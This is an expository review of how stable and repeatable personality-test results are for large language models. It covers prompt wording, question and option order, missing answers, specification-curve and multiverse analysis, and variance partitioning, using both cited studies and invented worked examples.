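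Their evidence for repeatability is better. They retested GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, during which the model's version changed. Its average openness stayed between 4.01 and 4.23. They tested the highest and lowest reading for each trait against that trait's average, and only one of these ten readings differed significantly.

Huang and colleagues tested all four models under the same 2,500 settings but did not report how often the models' ranking changed. Average agreeableness ranged only from 4.07 to 4.30, a gap smaller than any single model's standard deviation, so that ranking could easily depend on the setting. GPT-4 Turbo's lower neuroticism is more likely to hold across settings, since it averaged 1.48 and the next lowest model averaged 2.13.

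In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 693 questions from 39 instruments. They checked whether small changes to a prompt affected a model's ability to answer, and whether its answers stayed consistent when they reordered the options or negated the statement. Even simple changes considerably reduced the models' ability to answer, and most models had low consistency when the statement was negated.

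The tests of wording and option order measure prompt stability. Negation tests measure whether a model contradicts itself, which it can do in the same way in every run. Huang and colleagues suggest that Shu and colleagues found less stability because they tested smaller and less capable models. Later work gives this explanation some support.

### Shuffled questions in PERSIST

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, is one of the largest studies of prompt stability and was presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. According to the abstract, its framework, PERSIST, covers over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models, which are not open. The researchers used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism,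 narcissism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each.

The main experiments presented the questions one at a time, kept earlier answers in the conversation and used a temperature of 0. Variation between runs therefore came mainly from the order of the questions and the preceding answers. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

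That figure describes answers to individual questions, not trait scores. A trait score in the Big Five Inventory averages eight to ten items. If the answers to nine items vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1. If all nine rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.3. A shift of 0.1 would rarely matter, but a shift of 0.3 could reverse the order of two similar models. Answers given in a shared conversation are unlikely to be fully independent, because each can influence the next.

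Larger models' advantage in stability may also be partly an effect of the rating scale, as Tosato and colleagues themselves suggest. Their scores were more extreme, which leaves less room for variation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 when answers average 3, but only about 0.87 when they average 4.8.

When questions were paraphrased, keeping the conversation history made the four models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller models less consistent. A researcher who compares a large model with a small one could therefore get a different result depending on whether they keep the history.

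Tosato and colleagues tested whether models answer erratically because the items make no sense for software. They rewrote the items, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". The rewritten questionnaires produced about as much variation as the originals, so the human content of the items can't be the whole explanation. However, the researchers had not validated the new items as measures of the same traits.

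Letting a model reason before answering increased the variation in its answers. This happened with Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and with GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, where the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification in each run and so arrives at different answers.

These comparisons used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. The runs therefore differed in both question order and random sampling, so the extra variation may reflect lower repeatability instead of lower prompt stability. Repeating a single order many times would separate these two effects. For most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, reasoning also reduced perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the text it produces, so high confidence in an answer is poor evidence that the model would give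 it again.

Tosato and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires, and they did not test whether the differences between models were larger than the variation within each model. Their conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour is therefore broader than their data support.

### Recognising models from their answers

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave seven instruments on personality, moral attitudes and related subjects to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model completed every instrument five times in English and five times in Chinese. They sent each item in a fresh context at the provider's default temperature, so the repeated runs are a real test of repeatability.

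They measured it partly with an intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = (M(items) − M(error)) / (M(items) + (k − 1) M(error))

M(items) reflects how much the answers differ between items, M(error) reflects the inconsistency between runs, and k is the number of runs. With invented values of M(items) = 4.0, M(error) = 0.2 and k = 5, the coefficient is 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. Shao and colleagues found high values for most models in both languages. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi K2 was less consistent.

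The coefficient can stay the same even when the trait score changes, as it would if every answer rose by one point in the second run. The calculation also excludes any item that the model didn't answer in all five runs, such as one it answered three times and declined twice, so the published values somewhat overstate repeatability.

Profiles from the same model were much closer to each other than to those of other models. To test whether the models were recognisable, Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four of the five runs and tested them on the fifth. Using the answers alone, the classifiers identified the model 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The best accuracy with missing answers included was about 84%. A classifier trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones was 78% accurate, and accuracy in the other direction was 73%.

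The 84% figure comes from runs that used the same prompts as the training data, so a classifier could have relied on how a model responds to those prompts, including a tendency to favour one option. The tests across languages are harder and suggest that some of what distinguishes the models doesn't depend on exact wording. But the prompts had the same item order and structure in both languages, so a tendency tied to either could carry over.

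Shao and colleagues also compared two English prompts and their Chinese counterparts. The English prompts differ very little. One tells the model to "decide how accurately it describes you" and the other to "indicate how accurately it describes you", and everything after the answer options is identical. This change is much milder than those Gupta and colleagues made, but some models' scores still shifted noticeably, while those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini changed relatively little.

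The comparison can't show that the wording caused the shifts. Shao and colleagues ran the first prompt from 10 to 17 April 2026 and the second from 25 to 28 June, and they acknowledge that providers may have updated their models in between. Running the first prompt again in June would have separated the effect of wording from the effect of time.

Their measure of prompt sensitivity also includes ordinary variation between runs. It averages the absolute difference between scores under two prompts, and that average is above zero even if the prompts have identical effects. If a trait score is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, two runs of the same prompt will differ by about 0.11 on average. The measured difference is convincing evidence of a prompt effect only if it exceeds that baseline.

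### Missing answers

In the study by Shao and colleagues, 13.3% of items ended with no valid answer. This figure combines refusals, "N/A" replies and replies that the researchers could not match to an option, so it is not a refusal rate. Both prompts told the model to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, so many of the replies counted as invalid may have followed the instructions.

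The procedure also reduced the rate of unscored items, because when a model gave no valid answer, the researchers sent the item again, up to five attempts in all, and kept the first valid answer. Suppose a model declines an item 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. It would decline all five times in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of runs. The item would therefore receive a score in about two-thirds of runs, even though the model usually treats it as inapplicable.

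The share of items left unanswered ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also varied by language, with Kimi K2 leaving 34.1% of items unanswered in English but 6.5% in Chinese. Among the traits in the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, missing answers were most common for emotional stability (27.4%) and extraversion (24.9%). They were rare for moral disengagement and social dominance, whose items ask more for judgements about conduct and society than for self-descriptions.

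Missing answers make trait scores harder to compare. Shao and colleagues averaged whichever items a model had answered. If one model answers all ten extraversion items and another only six, their scores are based on different sets of items. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because a model may skip the same items every time. The pattern of missing answers alone was regular enough to identify the model 67% to 78% of the time.

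Tosato and colleagues instead discarded an entire run if it contained even one unusable answer. That keeps the questionnaires complete, but it may leave an unrepresentative set of runs if some question orders cause more failures than others. Both studies would be easier to interpret if they also reported scores based only on the items that every model answered.

### Option order and rankings in AuAu

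The clearest recent evidence on rank stability comes from *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes with 15 questionnaires designed for people. *AuAu* used a closed format, in which a model chose a point on an agreement scale, and an open format, in which it reasoned step by step in free text and three other models judged whether it had agreed with the statement. Each model's score was the share of its answers that endorsed an authoritarian position.

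They then reversed the order of the response options. Across models, the shares under the two orders had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 in the closed format (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.97) and 0.73 in the open format (0.52 to 0.88). A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It doesn't change if every model's score rises by the same amount, so these results are evidence about the models' relative positions, not about prompt stability.

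Reversing the options changed the average across models by only 0.03 in either format. Individual models could still have changed more, because increases and decreases cancel out in an average. The high correlation in the closed format is stronger evidence that most models kept roughly the same position.

Several features of the study made a high correlation more likely. The researchers averaged over 15 questionnaires and ten repeated runs, which removes much of the noise. They counted only whether an answer was authoritarian, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" had no effect. The questionnaires contained statements worded in both directions, which can cancel a general tendency to agree.

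The models also differed widely, with closed-format rates from about 18% to over 50%. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each option order adds independent noise of 2.7 points, the expected correlation is 10²/(10² + 2.7²), or 0.93. If the models were more alike, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same noise would reduce it to 0.69. The published correlation therefore doesn't show that option order is harmless when a researcher compares two similar models.

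The lower correlation in the open format may come partly from the judges. In a validation test, they detected only 38% of the answers that human annotators had classed as authoritarian. Missing so many answers adds noise even if the models' views don't change. Free text may also be less repeatable, since a model can reason differently each time.

Despite its lower correlation, the open format predicted behaviour better. Einwiller and colleagues gave the models realistic writing tasks on political issues and measured how often the resulting texts endorsed authoritarian views. Across 14 models, the median correlation with this measure was 0.65 for the open format (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.91) and 0.01 for the closed one (−0.47 to 0.61). Both intervals are wide, but the closed format showed no detectable correlation with the models' writing, even though it preserved their positions when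 the options changed order.

### Which disagreements remain

The findings of PERSIST and of Shao and colleagues are mostly compatible, because a model's answers can vary with question order and still differ from other models' answers. In PERSIST, answers to individual questions varied when the researchers shuffled the questionnaire within one conversation. Shao and colleagues sent each item separately in a fixed order and found that models were recognisable. Similarly, A and B in the invented example were recognisable under one prompt but lost a point under another.

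Huang and colleagues tested three ways of ordering the items in 100 settings and found no significant difference in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores over many runs. Tosato and colleagues measured the spread between runs and reported large effects from reordering. These results are also compatible, because if some orders raise a score and others lower it, the average can stay the same while single runs vary widely. Both findings imply that a researcher who uses a shared context should average over many orders.

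The results on option order are harder to reconcile. *AuAu* found that models largely kept their relative positions, while the four older models in Gupta and colleagues' study often changed places. Newer models may be less sensitive to option order, but *AuAu* also used more questionnaires, more repeats and a coarser score, so its results can't show which of these differences matters.

Gupta and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report conflicting findings on how much the prompt changes trait scores, and a more careful definition of stability doesn't explain a gap that large. In the first study, ChatGPT's openness fell by 1.91 points between the lettered prompt and the prompt with no option list. In the second, no instruction changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on any trait by more than 0.14 relative to the others.

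Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies to how Gupta and colleagues chose answers, saying that they took the most likely of five or ten responses instead of an average. This is a misreading, because Gupta and colleagues mention this method only to explain why they set the temperature close to 0, and Huang and colleagues set theirs to 0 as well. The difference in prompts is a better explanation. Huang and colleagues say they included all three of the earlier instructions, but they added a list of defined options to each. One of Gupta and colleagues' prompts had no such list, and it produced ChatGPT's lowest openness score. A failure to recode answers, if there was one, could account for more of the gap.

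It is also unknown whether models remain recognisable after a substantial change of prompt. Shao and colleagues used their second prompt only to measure sensitivity, and did not report training a classifier on one prompt and testing it on the other. A modest study could measure all four kinds of stability at once. Testing nine models with two instructions, two option orders, five repeats and the 50 IPIP items would take 9,000 requests, fewer than the 14,130 that Shao and colleagues planned for each of their prompts. Running the conditions in random order during the same week would keep model updates from being mistaken for prompt effects.

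## Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

A researcher who gives two models several versions of a personality test gets several answers to one question and needs a fair way to report them together. Psychologists have developed two overlapping methods for this, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. In both, the researcher reports results from every reasonable specification instead of choosing one.

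Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced multiverse analysis under that name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reexamined a published claim that fertility affects women's political attitudes and other outcomes differently depending on whether the women are in a relationship. Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom worked on the 2016 paper, describe the exercise as a post-mortem. Steegen's team used the original researchers' other publications to identify other ways they might have processed the data, and reported the p-values from 120 to 210 specifications. The purpose was to criticize the original work by showing what the researchers could plausibly have published instead.

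Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, proposed a three-step procedure: list the specifications, plot the results and test them jointly. They applied it to three findings from two papers, one about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one about the effect of giving hurricanes female or male names. They judged one finding robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

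Multiverse analysis and specification curve analysis differ mainly in how they plot and test results. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* contrasts the histogram and tile plot of a multiverse analysis with the sorted curve and formal inference of the newer specification curve method. The boundary is loose, though, and Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines, treat multiverse analysis as the general name and the specification curve as one way to display and test the results.

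### Listing the specifications

Simonsohn and colleagues set three conditions for including a specification: it must be justified by theory, statistically valid and not redundant.

To meet the first condition, a researcher has to decide exactly what quantity the study estimates. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, where AI agents tested the same hypotheses on the same data. Otherwise, one agent might have reported an odds ratio and another a risk difference, and their results would have seemed to disagree. For a comparison of two models, the quantity could be model A's mean extraversion score minus model B's, with both models given the same neutral system prompt.

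A specification is invalid if its result can't be used to answer the question, for example because A is given one option order and B the other. It is redundant if it must give the same result as one already on the list.

Short and colleagues warn that options can be defensible separately but not together. In a personality test, a researcher could reasonably ask for the answer in JSON or read the probabilities of the first token. Doing both would fail, because the first token of a JSON reply is usually a bracket.

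### Plotting the results

A specification curve has two panels. The upper panel shows the result of each specification as a point, usually with a confidence interval, in order from smallest to largest. The lower panel has a row for each analytic option, with a mark under the point for every specification that uses it. If the marks in a row cluster at one end, that option is associated with small or large results.

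This invented example has eight specifications, with the plot turned on its side as a table. The result is A's extraversion score minus B's.

| Difference | First option on the scale | Items | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | Very Inaccurate | Printed | Wording 1 |
| −0.05 | Very Inaccurate | Reworded | Wording 1 |
| 0.02 | Very Inaccurate | Printed | Wording 2 |
| 0.06 | Very Inaccurate | Reworded | Wording 2 |
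| 0.24 | Very Accurate | Printed | Wording 1 |
| 0.28 | Very Accurate | Reworded | Wording 1 |
| 0.33 | Very Accurate | Reworded | Wording 2 |
| 0.38 | Very Accurate | Printed | Wording 2 |

A scores higher in six of the eight specifications, so the directional consistency (the share of specifications in which the difference has the same sign) is 75%. The second column is more informative because it shows that A has a clear lead when the scale starts with "Very Accurate" but not when it starts with "Very Inaccurate", and the median difference of 0.15 describes neither case.

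Bertran and colleagues published a specification curve. Their agents tested whether stated ideology is more closely linked to policy positions among people who watch more television news. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, even though every agent had the same data and the same question. The lower panel showed the choices behind each estimate, including the number of control variables, the type of regression and how election years were combined.

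Hall and colleagues (2022), cited by Rohrer and colleagues, propose treating any result that occurs even once as a possible answer, provided that every specification on the list is justified. If readers take this approach instead of treating the most frequent result as the most probable, they cannot tell from the table whether A is more extraverted than B. Rohrer and colleagues concede that few researchers find this approach attractive, since journals favour papers that confirm something.

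### Testing the whole curve

The specifications all reuse the same people's answers, so an unusual sample can push all the results in the same direction. Ninety significant results from one dataset therefore don't count as ninety separate confirmations. To account for this, Simonsohn and colleagues compare the observed curve with curves produced under the null hypothesis that no effect exists.

In a randomized experiment, a researcher can produce a null curve by shuffling the labels that mark who received which treatment, then running every specification on the shuffled data. Observational data need a different method, which *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a software guide, sets out in steps:

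1. For each specification, subtract the estimated effect from the outcome, so that no effect remains in the adjusted data.
2. Draw people at random from the data set until the sample is as large as the original. The same person can come up more than once.
3. Run every specification on this one sample, which gives a null curve. Using the same people throughout preserves the dependence between specifications.
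4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 1,000.

The researcher then compares the observed curve with the null curves on three statistics. The first is the median effect. If 12 of 1,000 null curves have a median at least as far from zero as the observed one, the p-value is 0.012. The second is the share of specifications with a significant result in the predicted direction. The third is the average Z value, where Z is an estimate divided by its standard error. This average reflects how strong the evidence is in each specification, not only whether it passes a significance threshold.

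Suppose each difference in the table has a standard error of 0.07, and the researcher predicted that A would lead. Four of the eight differences are then significant in the predicted direction, and the average Z is 2.07.

A study of language models has no people to resample, so the researcher has to choose what to shuffle. One option is the labels "A" and "B" among the runs within each specification. The null hypothesis is then that the two models answer the same way under every prompt. If each run starts in a fresh context, the eight Z values are independent, and under this hypothesis their average would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35. An average of 2.07 is almost six standard deviations from zero, so the test would reject it decisively, although A's lead disappears when the researcher reverses the scale.

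The result is correct but not very useful, because two different models almost never answer identically. Rohrer and colleagues report a similar worry about human studies, that the null hypothesis behind the test of a whole curve may not be sensible and may not match what readers take the p-value to mean.

The researcher could shuffle by item instead. For each item, the two models' answers either keep their labels or swap them in every specification at once. This keeps the answers to an item together, much as the method for observational data keeps a person's answers together. Ten extraversion items allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements. If A scored higher on all ten items in every specification, only the true arrangement would produce a median that high, and the p-value would be about 0.001. If A's lead came from one or two items, many arrangements would match it. This test shows whether the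 lead is likely to extend to similar items, which is closer to a claim about extraversion. It can't show whether the lead would hold under a different prompt, so the researcher needs a separate criterion for that.

### Birth order and personality

The best-known use of a specification curve in personality research is *Probing Birth-Order Effects on Narrow Traits Using Specification-Curve Analysis* (Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2017). People have argued for a century about whether firstborn children grow up with different personalities from their younger siblings. Large studies had found negligible differences in the Big Five, but Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle asked whether narrower traits, such as patience or willingness to take risks, might differ.

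The researchers used a large representative sample. Their between-family analyses compared people from different families and included 6,500 to 10,500 people. Their within-family analyses compared siblings with each other and included only 900 to 1,200. Several analysis choices had no obviously right answer, including whether to control for age and whether to exclude people whose siblings were much older or younger. The researchers ran the analyses with different combinations of these choices and examined the specification curve for each trait.

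They found no meaningful effect of birth order on life satisfaction, locus of control (how far people feel in charge of their lives), interpersonal trust, reciprocity, risk taking, patience, impulsivity or political orientation. The curves did confirm a previously reported effect on intellect. This makes the null results more convincing, since the same method and sample could detect at least one effect. It gives less support to the null results from the within-family analyses, which could miss a small effect.

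Rohrer and colleagues later pointed out that the study's curves also show which specifications someone could pick to get almost any result. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications gave no significant difference, but a researcher who wanted one could usually have found it.

A study of models could include a check like the one on intellect. The researcher would compare ordinary model A with a copy instructed to play a shy character, using every specification. If the curve did not show lower extraversion in the shy copy, a flat curve for A and B would be weak evidence that the two models are equally extraverted.

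### Ninety specifications for two models

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models on the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, sending each item in a fresh context. The researcher settles on these choices:

- five versions of the items, namely the printed one and four checked paraphrases
- two option orders
- three system prompts, all wordings of one neutral instruction
- two extraction methods, written answers and token probabilities
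- two temperatures near the deployed setting, 0.7 and 1

Multiplying these gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 specifications, but 30 of them are redundant because specifications that use token probabilities give the same results at either temperature, as long as the software reports the probabilities before applying the temperature. Keeping the duplicates would distort the curve, because half of its points, instead of a third, would come from token probabilities.

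| Extraction method | Specifications | Items | Repeats | Models | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 60,000 |
| Token probabilities | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Total | 90 | | | | 63,000 |

Written answers need repeated runs, but one pass is enough for probabilities, which show only small numerical differences between runs. The 63,000 calls produce one curve for each of the five traits, with 90 differences on each curve.

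Analysis choices add specifications without requiring more model calls. If the researcher scores the same replies under two rules for refusals, each curve has 180 points and the cost is unchanged. The extra points add little information, especially when refusals are rare.

Unless a check shows that the two extraction methods agree, the researcher should draw one curve with 60 points and another with 30. Some commercial providers don't release token probabilities, so a study of their models would have only the 60-point curve.

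### Running only some of the specifications

A study of two models in one language needs relatively few calls, but the same design with nine models and three languages needs 850,500. Rohrer and colleagues note that running every specification may be infeasible in research on brain recordings, so researchers have to work out how to sample them. Short and colleagues also allow for computing only a sample of the multiverse.

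The simplest approach is to take a random sample. If the researcher draws 30 of the 90 specifications and gives the same 30 to both models, the expected number of calls falls to 21,000. If A has the higher score in 80% of the full set, the share in the sample will usually be within about 12 percentage points of 80%. A sample is much less reliable for finding rare failures. If A's lead reverses in only three of the 90 specifications, the sample has a 29% chance of missing all three.

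A fractional design spreads the sample evenly instead of leaving it to chance. Here the researcher keeps all 30 combinations of paraphrase, option order and system prompt, but runs each with only one of the three ways of getting an answer. For the first paraphrase, the assignment could look like this:

| First option on the scale | System prompt 1 | System prompt 2 | System prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
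| Very Inaccurate | Text at 0.7 | Text at 1 | Probabilities |
| Very Accurate | Text at 1 | Probabilities | Text at 0.7 |

For each further paraphrase, every entry moves one place along the cycle. Each way of getting an answer then appears ten times in all, five times with each option order, twice with each paraphrase, and three or four times with each system prompt. This also requires 21,000 calls.

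The researcher can still estimate the average effect of each choice, but is less likely to notice an effect that appears only in a particular combination. Such effects produced nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outliers in the study by Huang and colleagues. If the extraction methods disagree, the researcher is left with two short curves, with 20 points for written answers and ten for probabilities.

A third way to save money is to run all 90 specifications with three repeats instead of ten, which again takes 21,000 calls. This keeps every combination but makes each point on the curve noisier. If a model's answers to the same item have a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, and A's true lead on a ten-item trait is 0.1, about 8% of the written-answer specifications would show the wrong sign by chance alone with ten repeats, and about 22% would with three. The curve would look less consistent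 even though the models had not changed, so a researcher who cuts repeats has to allow for this noise when judging directional consistency.

### Specification curves for language models

The results on a specification curve can vary widely. In Vaccaro's study of anchoring, the 2,430 results ran from reversed effects to values above 1 on the anchoring index. In the usual form of this index, a value of 0.5 means that estimates moved half as far as the anchor did, and a value above 1 means that they moved further.

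Vaccaro points out that such a broad multiverse also makes it easy to fake a robustness check. A researcher who got mixed results from many models and prompts could select three models from different families, along with prompts to go with them, and truthfully report that all three show consistent, human-like anchoring. The number of models in a paper is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless readers know how many the researcher tried.

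Vaccaro offers the curve as an illustration, and it mixes choices that a stricter list would separate. It covers nine models and five questions, and it includes a system prompt with a human-like persona, which may change what the model is doing when it gives an estimate. Plotting a separate 54-point curve for each of the 45 combinations of model and question would show how much of the spread remains with both held fixed. A study comparing two models would plot the difference between them under each matching specification, so that the model was no longer one of the choices.

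Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, adapted the method for studies in which language models stand in for survey respondents. Their Prompt Specification Curve Analysis varies the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of worked examples in the prompt. The full multiverse had 2,592 cells across six models. They applied 600 specifications to three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

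The partisan signal, the difference between the answers that models give as Democrats and as Republicans, kept the same direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of the specifications for the three items. A permutation test put the threshold for a result beyond chance near 49%, and all three items exceeded it (p < 0.0001). Passing this threshold shows only that some partisan signal exists. On the third item, a researcher who picked one specification at random would still have had about a one in six chance of missing the signal or getting its direction wrong.

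The choice that mattered most depended on the topic. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variation in the answers and the choice of model for 6.5%, but on the other two items the choice of model mattered most. A researcher who checked robustness on one item and fixed the framing for the rest could therefore miss the choice that matters most on those items.

The models also got the direction of the partisan signal right more easily than its size. On the items that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large in the models' answers as in the real survey. A researcher can get the same exaggerated result across many specifications.

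These figures are probably more favourable than those from a comparison of two models' traits would be. A model asked to answer as a Democrat and then as a Republican has been told to play two different roles, and its training data contain plenty of material about how the parties disagree. Two commercial assistants with the same neutral system prompt may differ by only a few tenths of a point on agreeableness, and changing the order of the answer options could cancel that difference.

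No published study appears to have drawn a full specification curve for a difference in trait scores between models. The closest work compares a few prompts. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced TRAIT, a personality test written for language models, and compared it with two human questionnaires under three prompts each. Response patterns were steady across the prompts on TRAIT but varied on the human questionnaires. The paper also compared the traits of base models such as Llama 2 7B with those of their chat versions. Three prompts would give only three points on a curve, too few to show which choices the differences depend on. The more recent *AuAu* compared more models (17), but under only two option orders.

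The data for a proper specification curve may already exist. Anyone with the scores from each of Huang and colleagues' 2,500 settings could subtract one model's scores from another's in each setting and sort the differences. The models are old, but this would show how often a difference in average scores changes sign.

### Disagreement about the list

Rohrer and colleagues object that a multiverse persuades only readers who accept its list of variations. Their main example is a dispute about teenagers that specification curves had not settled. Orben and Przybylski (2019) drew curves from three data sets, with thousands of specifications, and concluded that any association between digital technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disagreed with some of the choices, drew their own curve from the same data and found a substantial negative association between social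 media use and girls' mental health.

A long list of specifications can still be badly chosen. Rohrer and colleagues describe a set of multiverse analyses in political science whose results varied enormously. Auspurg (2025) reanalysed the set with one clearly defined target and found that many of the specifications were no longer justified. Those specifications had produced much of the variation.

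Prompts make the problem worse in one respect, because a researcher can find the usual control variables in earlier papers, but there is no limit to the ways of wording an instruction. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) argues that studies comparing prompts find the best of a limited, arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions, and can't establish that any prompt is better in general. Similarly, a result that holds across a multiverse of five paraphrases may not hold for wordings the researcher didn't think to include.

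AI agents, rather than the researcher, could list the analyses to run. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyse a data set in many plausible ways and recorded every analysis. For a published result, they then computed an m-value, which is the probability that an analysis path would produce a claim at least as extreme. For a study in which 42 human teams had analysed the same data on immigration and support for welfare, 13.5% of the teams' results fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. We would expect about 5% if the teams had chosen their analyses as the agents did.

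A critic who would reject a researcher's list can still reject the researcher's choice of agents, because the distribution depends on which agents produce it and what they are told. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the share of analyses that supported a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for support, even after an AI auditor had removed invalid runs. No one has shown, either, that agents asked to write personality test prompts would cover the range that human researchers use.

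Miao and colleagues' experiment does support a simpler remedy: writing the list before seeing any results. They gave agents opposing beliefs about the same question and had them run ten rounds of analyses, each informed by the last. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they saw estimates and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which analysis to report. If people behave similarly, a list written in advance will reflect the researcher's hopes much less than one that grows during the study. Taking the prompts from earlier publications, as Gupta and colleagues did, limits the researcher's freedom further.

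The best reply to Rohrer and colleagues is that a multiverse can be useful even if a sceptic doesn't accept the list of specifications. If the researcher publishes the result of every specification, readers can remove the ones they reject. Someone who distrusts token probabilities can drop those 30 points from the 90 and look at the other 60. If A still leads, the objection doesn't affect the conclusion. If the lead disappears, both sides know they disagree about extraction methods and can investigate that directly. Part of the dispute between Orben's and Twenge's groups similarly came down to whether to look at all technology or only social media, and at all teenagers or only girls.

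Critics of a language model study, unlike critics of a survey, can also write the prompt they think is missing and run it on both models, as long as the provider still offers the same versions. Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines will do this often, so whoever writes the first list still has to do most of the work.

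## How much of the variation belongs to the model and how much to the prompt

A specification curve shows how much a result changes from one specification to the next. Variance partitioning estimates how much of that change comes from each source. If a researcher gives several models the same personality test under several prompts, the trait scores can differ for four reasons:

- Some models score higher than others on average across the prompts (the model effect).
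- Some prompts produce higher scores than others on average across the models (the prompt effect).
- A prompt moves some models' scores more than others', or in the opposite direction (the model-by-prompt interaction).
- A model answers the same prompt differently in another run (sampling noise).

The score of model m under prompt p in a single run is then

X = μ + a(m) + b(p) + c(m,p) + e

where μ is the overall average, a is the model effect, b is the prompt effect, c is the interaction and e is the noise. If the researcher subtracts model B's score from model A's under the same prompt, μ and b(p) cancel:

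X(A) − X(B) = a(A) − a(B) + c(A,p) − c(B,p) + noise

A prompt effect that all models share can therefore be large without affecting a comparison between them. The interaction does not cancel.

### The same averages with and without an interaction

These extraversion scores are invented and contain no noise. On the left, changing the prompt shifts every model's score by the same amount. On the right, each model and each prompt has the same average as on the left, but there is an interaction, so the effect of changing the prompt depends on the model.

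| Model | Shared shift, prompt 1 | Shared shift, prompt 2 | Interaction, prompt 1 | Interaction, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| B | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

With the shared shift, prompt 2 lowers every score by 0.4, but A leads B by 0.3 under both prompts. With the interaction, B leads by 0.1 under prompt 1 and A leads by 0.7 under prompt 2. A researcher who saw only the averages couldn't tell the two cases apart.

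Interactions between model and prompt can reverse model rankings even in tests with correct answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites a 2024 study of 25 tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues. In 15 of the tasks, at least two paraphrases of the prompt produced negatively correlated model rankings. *GYROval* uses only one prompt wording, so its confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt.

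### Eta squared

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the total variation that one source explains:

η² = SS(source) / SS(total)

SS stands for sum of squares. In the example, the three model averages differ from the overall average of 3.5 by 0.3, 0 and -0.3. Squaring these differences and counting each one twice, once per prompt, gives a model SS of 0.36. The two prompt averages are each 0.2 from the overall average. Squaring these distances and counting each one three times, once per model, gives a prompt SS of 0.24. The interaction SS is 0 on the left of the table and 0.16 on the right.

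| Source | η², shared shift | η², interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Prompt | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The interaction explains 21% of the variation here, less than half as much as the model effect, but that is enough to reverse the order of A and B. The 16% for question framing and 6.5% for model choice that Crainic and colleagues reported on gun control are also eta-squared values.

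A researcher who runs each prompt only once per model can't separate the interaction between model and prompt from noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that unmeasured noise also ends up in the estimated effects of models and prompts, and can make prompts seem more influential than they are.

Eta squared is above zero even when a source has no effect, because averages of noisy scores always differ a little. If a researcher divides N scores among L prompts that all have the same effect, the expected value is (L − 1)/(N − 1). Five such prompts with ten runs each would appear to explain 4/49, or about 8%, of the variation on average. In one analysis of Qwen2.5-72B, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports an eta squared of 0.038 for the Big Five traits. Random permutations gave 0.029 on average,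 so the observed value could easily be due to chance (p = 0.249).

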